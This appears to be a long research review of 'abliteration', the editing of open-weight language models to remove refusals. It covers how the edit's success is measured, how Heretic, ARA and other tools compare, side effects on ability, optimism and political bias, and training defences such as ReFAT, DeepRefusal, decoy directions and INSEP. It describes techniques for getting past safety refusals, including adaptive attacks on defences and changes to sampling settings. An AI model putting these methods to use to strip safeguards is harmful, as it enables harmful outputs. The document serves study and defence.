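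Heretic detects refusals by searching the first 100 tokens of an answer for 33 stock phrases, so it can miss refusals worded differently. In one unreviewed report that Young cites, the phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a language model acting as judge found more than 33.

Young's own data did not show the same undercount, though he had expected them to. Averaged over the 42 edited models, the results of the phrase search and WildGuard differed by half a point. On individual models, however, they differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. The search for edits also optimises the phrase count, so it can favour edits that make a model avoid the phrases without making it help.

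**Late disclaimers.** The phrase search can also count too many refusals, because an edited model may fully comply and then add a warning that contains a stock phrase. When Young searched whole answers instead of the first 100 tokens, the phrase search gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. For the eight public models, it gave 22.9 percent, compared with WildGuard's 6.4 percent on the same answers.

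**Imperfect judges.** Classifier models make mistakes as well. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, had people label 7,040 answers from unedited models and compared the labels with those of automatic judges. They counted an answer as compliance if it gave substantial help with the request, even if it opened with an apology. An answer that opened with "Sure" but gave no help counted as a refusal. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

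$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 70 percent of the answers were refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would agree with people 70 percent of the time and still have a kappa of zero.

| Judge | Kappa against human labels |
|---|---|
| Stock-phrase search | 0.37 |
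| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| Small language models fine-tuned on the human labels | about 0.81 |

If a judge and human raters label about the same number of answers as refusals, a kappa of 0.37 means they agree on roughly 73 percent of answers, and 0.61 means roughly 84 percent. Arditi and colleagues used the phrase search and Llama Guard 2 in 2024, which is one reason to be cautious about exact figures from that period. But Llama Guard scores low partly because it judges whether an answer is safe, not whether it is a refusal.

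Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the answers of edited models. Young found that WildGuard's agreement with the phrase search fell from a kappa of 0.73 on the original models to about 0.4 on the edited ones. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard still agreed closely, at 0.82, though similar classifiers may make the same mistakes.

An edit can damage a model so badly that it writes repetitive or meaningless text, as happened to the recurrent network that Marshall and colleagues tested. A phrase search counts such text as a success because it contains no refusal. In Young's study, it made up at most 0.6 percent of any model's answers, probably because the cap on KL divergence ruled out the most damaging edits. Models edited without a cap are more likely to have this problem.

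Heretic reports refusals on the same 100 prompts it uses to choose the edit, which can make the reported count too low. Suppose 100 candidate edits each have a true refusal rate of 10 percent, and their counts on those prompts differ only by chance. The lowest count would typically be 3 or 4, and a publisher would report it, but 100 new prompts would probably give about 10 refusals.

In Young's data, the method with the fewest refusals on the search prompts was also best on the new prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons. For ARA, in three of the four main pairs, the search counts and the final test gave different results on whether the newer model was harder to edit.

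A low refusal count also means little without the original model's count for comparison. Mistral-Small-2409 refused only 56 percent of the harmful prompts before editing. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost no security requests, so an edited copy that answered all of them would barely differ from the original.

### Answers that neither refuse nor do harm

A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer. In Young's four main pairs, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1 percent of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, while WildGuard labeled 55.8 percent as harmful.

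On average, these edited models refused about 32 of every 100 harmful prompts. They gave harmful answers to about 51 according to the first classifier, or 38 according to the second. The remaining 17 to 30 answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Some may resemble the answer in which Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama politely explained that the Earth is round. Others may have been incomplete, because about two thirds of the non-refusals reached the 512-token limit. Longer answers might have raised the harmful share.

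These labels describe what the text looks like. Neither classifier checks whether the instructions in an answer would work.

### One fixed edit on 24 models

Young used a search to adapt the edit to each model, but Hadetskyi and colleagues applied a single procedure to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. They used the same security-themed prompts to find a direction in each model and projected it out of a fixed share of the layers. They then counted stock refusal phrases in the answers to 360 harmful prompts on six subjects.

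The effect was much weaker than in Young's study. On average, refusals fell by 22 points for misinformation, 16 for cybercrime and 8 for copyright, though copyright refusals rose in some models. The largest overall drop was about 48 points, in Gemma-3-1B, while refusals in Mistral Large did not change.

Model size did not predict the result. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, lost 23 points, whereas Mistral Large, with 123 billion, lost none. Qwen3-8B lost 39 points and Qwen3-14B, from the same family, lost about one.

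Hadetskyi and colleagues think that the type of safety training best predicts how much a model loses. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, lost a median of about 30 points. Those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lost 5 to 8. This evidence isn't strong, because most developers used one training method for all their models, so the method's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else the developer did. Qwen3-8B, which the researchers list as trained with GRPO, was also one of the models that lost the most.

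Their "resistant" models resist mainly this method. The researchers acknowledge that other tools can edit Mistral Large, but the edited model then loses its refusals on every subject, which they did not want. The refusal rate of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small they tested fell by less than one point. Young edited the next version of that model, and two of his four methods cut its refusal rate from 74 to about 4 percent. The two tests used different prompts and judges, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

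The recipe may partly explain this. It contrasted harmful security requests with harmless ones on the same subject, and Petrov's directions, which were also topic-matched, failed on a small Qwen model. The choice of layers also mattered, since two ways of choosing them gave results up to 70 points apart on the same model. The researchers also noticed that edited models complied less as requests moved further from the prompts used to find the direction. A fixed recipe is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of what a determined person could achieve.

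### How a model's architecture can blunt the edit

Four of Young's eight larger models, the Gemmas and the OLMos, rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets some of the removed direction back in. Young built a version of MPOA that corrects for the rescaling and tried it on all four. Refusals fell by a further 3 to 8 points on the OLMo models, 4 on Gemma 2 and 20 on Gemma 4.

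The OLMo generations still differed by 57 points after the correction. The correction also lowered Gemma-4-31B's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, by 53 points. Some of that model's extra loss of refusals may therefore come from a stronger and more damaging edit.

The complete failure of difference-in-means on Gemma-4-31B needs another explanation. In 100 trials, the search found no edit that brought refusals below 98 of 100 on the search prompts unless the KL divergence went above 3, thirty times the cap. Work on Gemma 3 suggests that a few of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream may be far larger than the others and dominate the difference between the two means, so the direction mostly reflects them and has little to do with refusal. *Projected Abliteration* clipped extreme values in Gemma 3 12B for a similar reason. Young did not test this explanation, and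 it would not by itself explain why the older of his two Gemma models responded to the edit, since both have some unusually large scaling factors.

The newer Qwen models alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, which carries a running summary from one token to the next. Some of the information behind a refusal may travel in that summary, where an edit aimed at the residual stream would miss it, though this is a conjecture.

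Many of the largest models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that refusal is spread across these experts and that some can partly compensate for changes to others. In their test, the edit was less effective on average on mixture-of-experts models than on ordinary (dense) ones, though the results for the two groups overlapped a good deal. Young tested only dense models, so his results may not carry over to the trillion-parameter models.

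### Harmless prompts and general ability

Users also complain that models refuse harmless requests, and the edits reduced these refusals too. Young tested each model on 350 harmless prompts, most of them from XSTest, and refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the failed difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B.

He then ran five standard benchmarks covering knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. Average scores across the five changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points, so most of the edited models were nearly as capable as their originals. Scores on single benchmarks sometimes fell much further. OLMo 2 lost 13 points on one set of programming tasks after the ARA edit.

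First-token KL divergence was almost unrelated to the loss of ability. The drop in the probability of the original model's complete answers under the edited model was a better indicator.

Hadetskyi and colleagues measured little loss either. The largest drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their edits also removed fewer refusals, and MMLU would not show a loss in programming like the one Young measured.

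### What a sound audit would include

Young proposes a minimum standard for anyone who wants to claim that a model resists the edit or that a tool succeeds. Together with the comparisons he recommends elsewhere in the paper, it comes to this:

- the unedited model, tested on the same prompts;
- at least one direction-based method and one optimisation-based method such as ARA;
- two or more searches with different seeds for each model and method;
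- test prompts from more than one source, none of them used in the search;
- at least two automatic judges;
- results at more than one limit on side effects;
- a check of complete answers to harmless prompts, along with capability tests.

People should also read some of the answers. For each pair of models, Young suggests labelling 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree, in case both judges are wrong. If a judge errs on about 10 percent of the disputed answers, 100 labels would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points.

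His own study falls short of this standard because he had no human labels and ran a second seed only on the small pair. Searching with a second seed on the larger models would not have taken long. A 100-trial search on one of them took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for ARA on a single data-centre graphics card, though testing the resulting models takes further time.

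An audit of how well a release withstands editing should also include the strongest edited copies that other people have published, since half of those Young tested beat his own. Its results would still apply only to the way the models were run. Young turned off reasoning, and a reasoning model can decide to refuse while it thinks. He also took only the single most probable answer to each prompt. In earlier work he cites, changing only the settings for choosing the next token raised the rate of harmful behaviour in 11 unedited open models from zero to more than 95 percent. Users can change those settings, so a model that still refuses in a test like Young's might refuse less often in use.

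## What else the edit changes

Besides refusing less, edited models differ from their originals in how readily they agree, how they judge uncertain questions and how often they correct a false premise. These differences make it harder to defend the startup Abliteration's claim that everything except refusal carries over unchanged to its hosted model. Arditi and colleagues made a narrower claim, that their edit "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". Tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly support it, with some large exceptions.

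### The first tests of damage

Arditi and colleagues tested their 13 models and the edited copies on six benchmarks. Five test general knowledge (MMLU), school science, common sense (two tests) and multi-step school math word problems (GSM8K). On these five, the average drop was less than one point, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 percent on GSM8K and lost two points on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost just over a point on MMLU and on one of the common-sense tests.

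The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. All 13 models scored lower on it after the edit, by 1.0 to 5.9 points (about 3.2 on average). Most of these drops would mean little on their own, but if the edit had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall only about once in 8,000 tries.

The researchers note that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model's usual answer is close to a refusal. They asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model said the question rested on a misconception. The edited model conceded there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons a government might have for hiding the truth. The edit doesn't always have this effect, as the edited Llama-3 70B's answer about the flat Earth showed.

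*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer test. Scores on three general benchmarks moved by at most one point, while TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points. Translation quality barely changed. The share of summaries that judges flagged as sanitised fell from 12.3 to 3.7 percent, which is an improvement for a court that needs an accurate account of a violent crime.

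Arditi and colleagues consider every measure they used flawed. They also ran the benchmarks without the chat template, as a public leaderboard does, so the scores come from a slightly different setting from the one most people use.

### Lost performance and a repair

Labonne reported a less favourable result in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. He edited Daredevil-8B, which he had made by merging several models. It had the highest MMLU score of any model its size on the same leaderboard. The edited copy did worse on every benchmark he ran.

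His method may be part of the reason. He chose a direction by reading the model's answers to four harmful prompts. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, he did not check how much each candidate direction changed the model's answers to harmless prompts.

Labonne tried to repair the model by training it further with direct preference optimisation, which took almost seven hours on six professional graphics cards. This recovered most of the lost performance, except on GSM8K, and he suggests that the training data needed more mathematics. He didn't give the unedited model the same training, so some of the recovery may be improvement that any model would have gained. The repair also removes much of abliteration's appeal, because it requires the training that the method was supposed to avoid.

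### Four tools compared

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares four editing tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Heretic ran on all 16 models, DECCP on 11, ErisForge on 9 and FailSpy's library on 5. Heretic searched through 50 trials per model, while DECCP and ErisForge made a single pass with default settings.

Only three models had complete benchmark scores before and after editing, and only for three of the tools. On MMLU and a common-sense test, no edit lowered a score by more than 1.6 points. The effect on mathematics scores varied much more. The table gives the GSM8K score of each original model and the change in points after each edit. The last column gives the KL divergence of the Heretic edit, measured on the first token of replies to 100 harmless prompts.

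| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge | KL divergence (Heretic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.317 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 | 0.248 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so most of these changes, including the 1.5-point gain, could be due to chance. The 18.8-point loss is too large to be chance, and it means that Yi solved about a quarter fewer problems after the Heretic edit.

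Young measured refusals only for the Heretic edits, so DECCP and ErisForge may have preserved the models' mathematical ability partly by removing less refusal. He also ran each edit only once, and his November 2026 study showed how much Heretic's results vary with the random seed. His comparison therefore does not establish that DECCP and ErisForge are safer tools. In the later study, which capped the KL divergence, most edited models kept nearly all of their general ability.

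An edit can change a model's outputs a lot and still leave many refusals. Young reports Heretic's refusal counts for eight models. The two with by far the largest KL divergences, Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, also kept the most refusals, at 42 and 54 out of 100.

### Why the edit can damage other abilities

Removing a direction removes everything the model represents along it. If a model uses the refusal direction only for refusal, the edit affects nothing else, but Cristofano found that the raw refusal direction in one small model partly overlapped with directions for logic and coding. Suppose the model uses a vector of length 10 for arithmetic, and this vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the refusal direction. The edit removes a component of length 2, leaving a vector of length $\sqrt{100 - 4} \approx 9.8$. Most later computations would change little, but one that relies on the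 missing component would fail.

An experiment on a very different ability gives firmer evidence that the refusal direction does more than control refusal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect it. It scored each model by its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, so a model could not do better by saying "yes" more often. Partly removing the refusal direction improved the best scores of five models by 15 to 58 points, while removing a random direction of the same strength mostly did not help. The average gains were smaller, and close to zero in one model at the setting used for the comparison.

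Young suggests that refusal may share circuits with mathematical reasoning, but he didn't test this, and the results for Yi don't settle it. If the overlap were a fixed property of the model, any edit that removed its refusals equally well should also have hurt its mathematics, but nobody knows whether the DECCP and ErisForge edits were that effective at removing refusals.

Shrinking of the weight matrices may also contribute to the differences, but it probably doesn't explain them on its own. Although DECCP offers norm preservation, which is meant to prevent the shrinking, ErisForge did about as well in the table, and Young doesn't describe it as preserving norms.

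### Why a small KL divergence can mislead

KL divergence tracked ability only loosely in Young's results, although he treated a value below 0.1 as a sign of excellent preservation. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of the eight models but lost 4.5 points in mathematics, while Mistral had a divergence seven times as high and lost almost nothing. The 2024 edit of Qwen 7B had a divergence of 0.069, also below 0.1, and lost 6.3 points on GSM8K.

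The first token of a reply is often a word such as "To" or "First", which a model can choose correctly without doing any arithmetic. Errors come later and accumulate. If a problem takes eight steps and the original model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it solves $0.95^8$, or about 66 percent, of such problems. If the edit lowers the success rate at each step to 92 percent, the model solves $0.92^8$, or about 51 percent.

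The KL divergence at each of those steps, counting only whether the step is right or wrong, is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.92} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.08} \approx 0.007 .$$

This divergence is less than a tenth of the usual limit, yet the model has lost 15 points. A low divergence on everyday prompts therefore can't rule out damage to tasks that need many correct steps in a row. The only reliable check is to run tasks that test the ability in question. In tests by Carleo and colleagues, for example, more than 93 percent of the programs that edited models wrote were syntactically valid, but the researchers caution that their comparison measures compliance, not code quality.

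### More optimistic decisions

Benchmarks with right answers can't show whether an edit changes a model's judgement on questions without clear answers. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with share prices, which are nearly unpredictable from week to week, so any consistent difference between a model and its edited copy would reflect inclination rather than skill.

Fafuła compared two original models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with copies edited by a single publisher. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, and had to say whether a share would go up or down in the coming week, how confident it was, and what the best argument against its decision was. Fafuła asked for five answers for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, which made 5,400 decisions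 per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused.

| Difference between edited and original model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" decisions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła had predicted it, and it appeared in both rising and falling weeks and in 16 of the 18 weeks for each pair. The edited models were no better at investing. The edited Gemma did better than the original when the market rose and worse when it fell, as one would expect from a model that bets on rises more often.

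The results on doubt are weaker. Fafuła predicted that the edited models would express low confidence less often, but almost none of the models expressed low confidence at the threshold he set. He also finalized his list of uncertainty words only after the run. Gemma's average confidence fell very slightly, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent. Fafuła argues that the shifts in confidence in opposite directions count against the idea that edited models simply speak more freely, but his argument depends heavily on the small fall in Gemma's average.

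His results come from one task in Polish and one publisher's edits, whose exact procedure isn't public. The main index also rose by 15 percent during the period he studied. He didn't test a random edit of similar size, so the optimism may come from disturbing the weights rather than from removing refusal. He also acknowledges that the optimism may be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable.

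Fafuła also found that edited models can differ from their originals in more than their weights. The edited Gemma came with an older chat template, which garbled the instructions it received. He discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. If a downloaded model behaves oddly, a fault of this kind may be the cause.

### Political bias that survives the edit

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) used questions about Taiwan to test whether edited models are neutral, as people who want models without political censorship might expect. Ko compared two original models with edited copies that other people had published. The originals were Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba.

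Ko used 22 pairs of statements. In most pairs, one statement agreed with the constitution and government of Taiwan, whose official name is the Republic of China, and the other with the position of the People's Republic of China. The models judged each statement in English and in Chinese written with traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and simplified characters, which mainland China uses. Software converted the characters one by one, so the two Chinese versions had the same wording. Each model's score is the average over the pairs of

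$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Taiwan's position}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Beijing's position}),$$

which ranges from +1, for a model that always sides with Taiwan's position, to −1, for one that always sides with Beijing's. The table gives the scores on the 16 pairs about sovereignty.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English | Traditional minus simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | 0.53 |
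| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

The edit hardly changed the gap between simplified and traditional Chinese. The original Bolt gave a 91 percent probability of "yes" to the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the statement was in simplified characters, and 6 percent when it was in traditional ones. On similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the gap was at most 2 percentage points for every model, so the models weren't simply worse at reading simplified Chinese.

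The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited copy refused none. The edited copy's scores also moved towards Taiwan's position. But it still affirmed in all three versions that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with probabilities between 77 and 98 percent, and it sometimes used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral.

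After the edit, Bolt mainly became more likely to say "yes", agreeing more often with the statements on both sides. In a small pilot, one of its answers had flipped to say that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and Ko had taken this as a sign that the edit exposed a hidden bias. The full experiment showed that the original model had been nearly undecided, with a 42 percent probability of "yes", and that a general increase in agreement had pushed this to 60 percent.

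Ko suggests that the bias comes from the text the models learned from. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, terms typical of Beijing's framing appeared in 14.5 percent of the simplified-character documents that mentioned Taiwan, compared with 3.9 percent of the traditional-character ones. Neither company's training data was available to check. If Ko is right, this would explain why the bias survived the edit.

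A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect than the edit. It stated Taiwan's position as fact and raised the edited Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko presumes that a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well.

Each original model had one edited copy, all the models were compressed to two bits per weight, and the edit to Bolt was incomplete in some matrices. The original Bolt had refused only one of 243 open questions, so its results can't show how a model changes when it loses many refusals. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and says the reference position is his own. The comparison between scripts depends less on that choice, because each script was compared with the same reference statements.

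### What "uncensored" means for a user

The word describes how often a model declines, and a user can reasonably expect an edited model to decline less. It doesn't mean that the model is neutral, that it will point out a false premise, or that it will make the same decisions as the original. Several of the changes, including the UFO answer, the extra "up" decisions and Bolt's "yes" answers, look like a greater readiness to go along with the user or the question. Nobody has tested whether they have a common cause, and the pattern isn't uniform, since the edited Qwen in Ko's study became less likely to agree with Beijing's statements.

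A novelist who wants a violent scene may never notice the change, but someone who has the edited Gemma judge 100 shares would get about 12 more "up" decisions than from the original, and could not detect the difference from the answers. Before relying on an edited model for decisions, a user can run it beside the original on the same task, in the language and script they will use. For yes-or-no questions, it also helps to ask the opposite question, because a model that has become more agreeable may say yes to both.

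## Whether training can make refusals resist editing

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to change a model before release so that it keeps refusing after someone edits it. Most of these defences did well in their inventors' own tests but less well in a larger comparison published in November 2026, where a short round of fine-tuning got past all seven defences it covered.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

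A model trained with its refusal direction intact is under little pressure to learn another way of refusing, so Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the direction during safety training. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt all lower a harmful request's activations along the refusal direction, and that resetting this component to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the jailbreaks from working. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar effect with one string on one model. If prompts and edits both work by suppressing the same signal, a model that can refuse without it should resist both.

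A method called ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. For some of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction from the residual stream, so the model can reduce its error only by learning to refuse without that direction. Because fine-tuning changes the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four training steps.

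Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They compute the refusal direction once, before training, and then remove it at a random half of the layers and a random half of the tokens within those layers. They also train the model on replies that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, which teaches it to stop partway through a harmful answer.

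Both teams then ablated the refusal direction while the models ran. The table gives the attack success rate under ablation with and without the defence.

| Model | ReFAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 92.5% → 0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | not tested | 90.4% → 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | not reported |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 78.9% → 0.0% |

The teams used different prompts and judges, which may explain why their scores for the undefended Llama-3 8B differ so much. In Yu and colleagues' test, refusal training without ablation barely helped, and ablation still succeeded on Llama-3 8B 50.8 percent of the time. With ReFAT, ablation succeeded 10.4 percent of the time, the same rate at which the original model gave harmful answers with no attack.

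Xie and colleagues say that DeepRefusal cuts attack success by about 95 percent, but this figure covers six kinds of attack, only two of which use ablation. Its weakest result in the paper's table is on Llama-2 7B. Ablating a direction computed from the original Llama-2 no longer affected the defended model, but ablating one computed from the defended model still succeeded on 36.9 percent of requests. Training had apparently shifted part of the refusal signal to a new direction instead of making refusal independent of any direction.

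The protection also depends on how often the refusal direction is removed during training. When Xie and colleagues removed it with probability 0.3 on Llama-3 8B, ablation still succeeded on 73.5 percent of requests. Success fell to 3.3 percent at 0.5 (0.2 percent in the main experiment) and to zero at 0.7. But over-refusal rose from 20.0 percent with no removal to 28.5 percent at 0.5 and 40.5 percent at 0.7.

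The two papers report different results from recomputing the refusal direction during training. Yu and colleagues reported that ablation then succeeded on 10.4 percent of requests to Llama-3 8B. Xie and colleagues used their own version of the procedure and reported 75.8 percent on the same model. The two groups used different training data and settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

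Both defences changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than a point. On MT-Bench, which marks conversations out of ten, ReFAT lowered Llama-3 8B's score from 7.24 to 6.98, and DeepRefusal lowered it from 6.89 to 5.94. With ReFAT, Mistral 7B answered 88.4 percent of the harmless prompts from XSTest, down from 92.4 percent. The four models trained with DeepRefusal refused between 8.5 and 30.5 percent of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, but Xie and colleagues give no figures for the unmodified models, so the increase is unknown.

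### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because chat models refuse in nearly the same few words every time, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with their answers.

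They then abliterated each model, choosing the direction that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70 percent of answers coherent. Models without the extra training refused 93 to 100 percent of 550 harmful questions before the edit and 14 to 21 percent after it. Models with the extra training refused 100 percent before and 91 to 97 percent after.

The edit also did more damage to the defended models. The defended Llama-2 7B fell from 46.4 to 41.8 percent on MMLU, and about 11 percent of its answers became incoherent. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. This helps the defence, since the person who makes the edit ends up with a less capable model.

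Some of the benefit may come from the additional safety training rather than the wording, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with short refusals. Their judge also sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, so a defended model that gave its harmless overview and never reached the refusal would count as having refused.

The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point. The more noticeable drawback is that every refusal, including refusals of harmless requests, becomes a short essay that ends with a moral. The researchers acknowledge that the extra length could annoy users.

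### Disguising the signal

Other defences interfere with the measurement that abliteration starts from. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that a model writes a faint random vector, the alias, wherever it used to write along the refusal direction. In its simplest form, the change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream is

$$\tilde W = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W + a\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W ,$$

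where $a$ is the alias. The first two terms are abliteration itself, and the third puts the alias in place of what they removed. Take the example matrix from earlier, with $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $a = (0.1, -0.1)$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the original matrix writes $(3, 4)$, the abliterated one writes $(0, 0)$, and the aliased one writes $(0.5, -0.5)$. Truong then corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that they respond to the alias roughly as they used to respond to the refusal direction.

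Truong scored how strongly models lean towards refusing, with higher scores meaning more refusal. Abliteration lowered Gemma-2 9B's score from 7.1 to −16.0. With aliases, the score after abliteration was −1.3, which is much better but still a large loss of refusal. Llama-3 8B's score fell from 10.0 to only 5.7 without aliases, and it was 7.8 after abliteration with them. Arditi and colleagues' edit had nearly eliminated this model's refusals, so the edit in this test was probably weak for Llama, and the result provides little evidence about stronger edits.

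Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 1.4 points, while Gemma's fell from 56.2 to 33.6 percent. Few developers would accept Gemma's loss in a model they want people to use. Truong attributes that loss to the larger edit that an automatic search chose for Gemma.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a decoy signal instead of shrinking the true one. It overwrites or adjusts a few of the MLP neurons that have the least influence on the MLP's output, so that on harmful prompts they write large vectors at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the model in the running example adds 20 units along $(0.8, -0.6)$ whenever it reads a harmful prompt. The harmful mean moves from $(4, 3)$ to $(20, -9)$, and the difference between the means changes from $(3, 4)$ to $(19, -8)$. The new difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the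 refusal direction, so an edit based on it mainly targets the decoy.

The procedure requires no fine-tuning and takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics card for each combination of settings. Under standard ablation, attack success stayed below 10 percent in six model families, and on Llama-3 8B it fell from 85 to 1.8 percent. Heretic's success rate fell from 88.7 to 18 percent, counting the most successful of 200 trials.

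An attacker who knew about the decoys and adapted to them succeeded 65 percent of the time. The adapted attack succeeded 58 percent of the time against the best fine-tuned defence in the same comparison. Muhamed and colleagues report that the defended Llama still complied with harmless requests.

*INSEP* trains the model so that there is less of a signal to measure. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan, measure how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts at each layer:

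$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}} .$$

Here $m$ is the average component along the direction for each set of prompts, and $v$ is the variance, which measures how widely the prompts scatter around that average. In the running example the averages are 4.8 and −0.2. If both variances are 1, then $d = 25/2 = 12.5$. If training moves the averages to 2.8 and 1.8 and the variances stay the same, $d$ falls to 0.5, and the two sets mostly overlap. Without the division by the variances, training could lower the score just by making all the activations smaller.

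Each training step uses the prompts that the model currently separates most clearly. Other parts of the training objective reward the model for reproducing its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts. Because the model must keep refusing while it loses the difference along that direction, it is pushed to represent refusal in some other form. On Qwen2.5 7B, the training had little effect on ordinary users. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, and the model's MMLU score didn't fall.

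### Seven defences under the same attacks

Before late 2026, nobody had tested most of these defences against the same attacks. According to a survey in the INSEP paper, earlier defence papers each tested their method against at most one form of abliteration, and papers introducing new edits mostly tested them on undefended models. Claims that a model "resists abliteration" were therefore often based on tests of one version of one edit.

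Brugere and colleagues trained seven defences, including their own, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model with plain ablation, the affine version by Marshall and colleagues, the self-organising-map method, Heretic, and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply). They measured harm, whether the defended model still gave coherent and direct answers, how often it refused harmless prompts, and how far its MMLU score had fallen.

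Their overall score multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm, the worst of the three measures of answer quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that remains. The refusal aliases on Qwen2.5 7B show why the score includes more than harm. Harm averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the lowest results. But only 53 percent of the answers addressed the question, and the model kept 85 percent of its MMLU score. The overall score is therefore $0.94 \times 0.53 \times 0.85 \approx 0.42$, lower than the undefended model's 0.47.

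| Defence | Average overall score | Models on which it scored below no defence | Harm after Heretic, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0 of 8 | 0.17 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.56 | 3 of 8 | 0.91 |
| ART (trains against simulated ablation) | 0.56 | 2 of 8 | 0.60 |
| LAT (trains against disturbances in the stream) | 0.52 | 2 of 8 | 0.86 |
| Booster (designed against fine-tuning) | 0.47 | 3 of 8 | 0.77 |
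| No defence | 0.47 | | 0.85 |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 5 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.38 | 4 of 7 | 0.05 |

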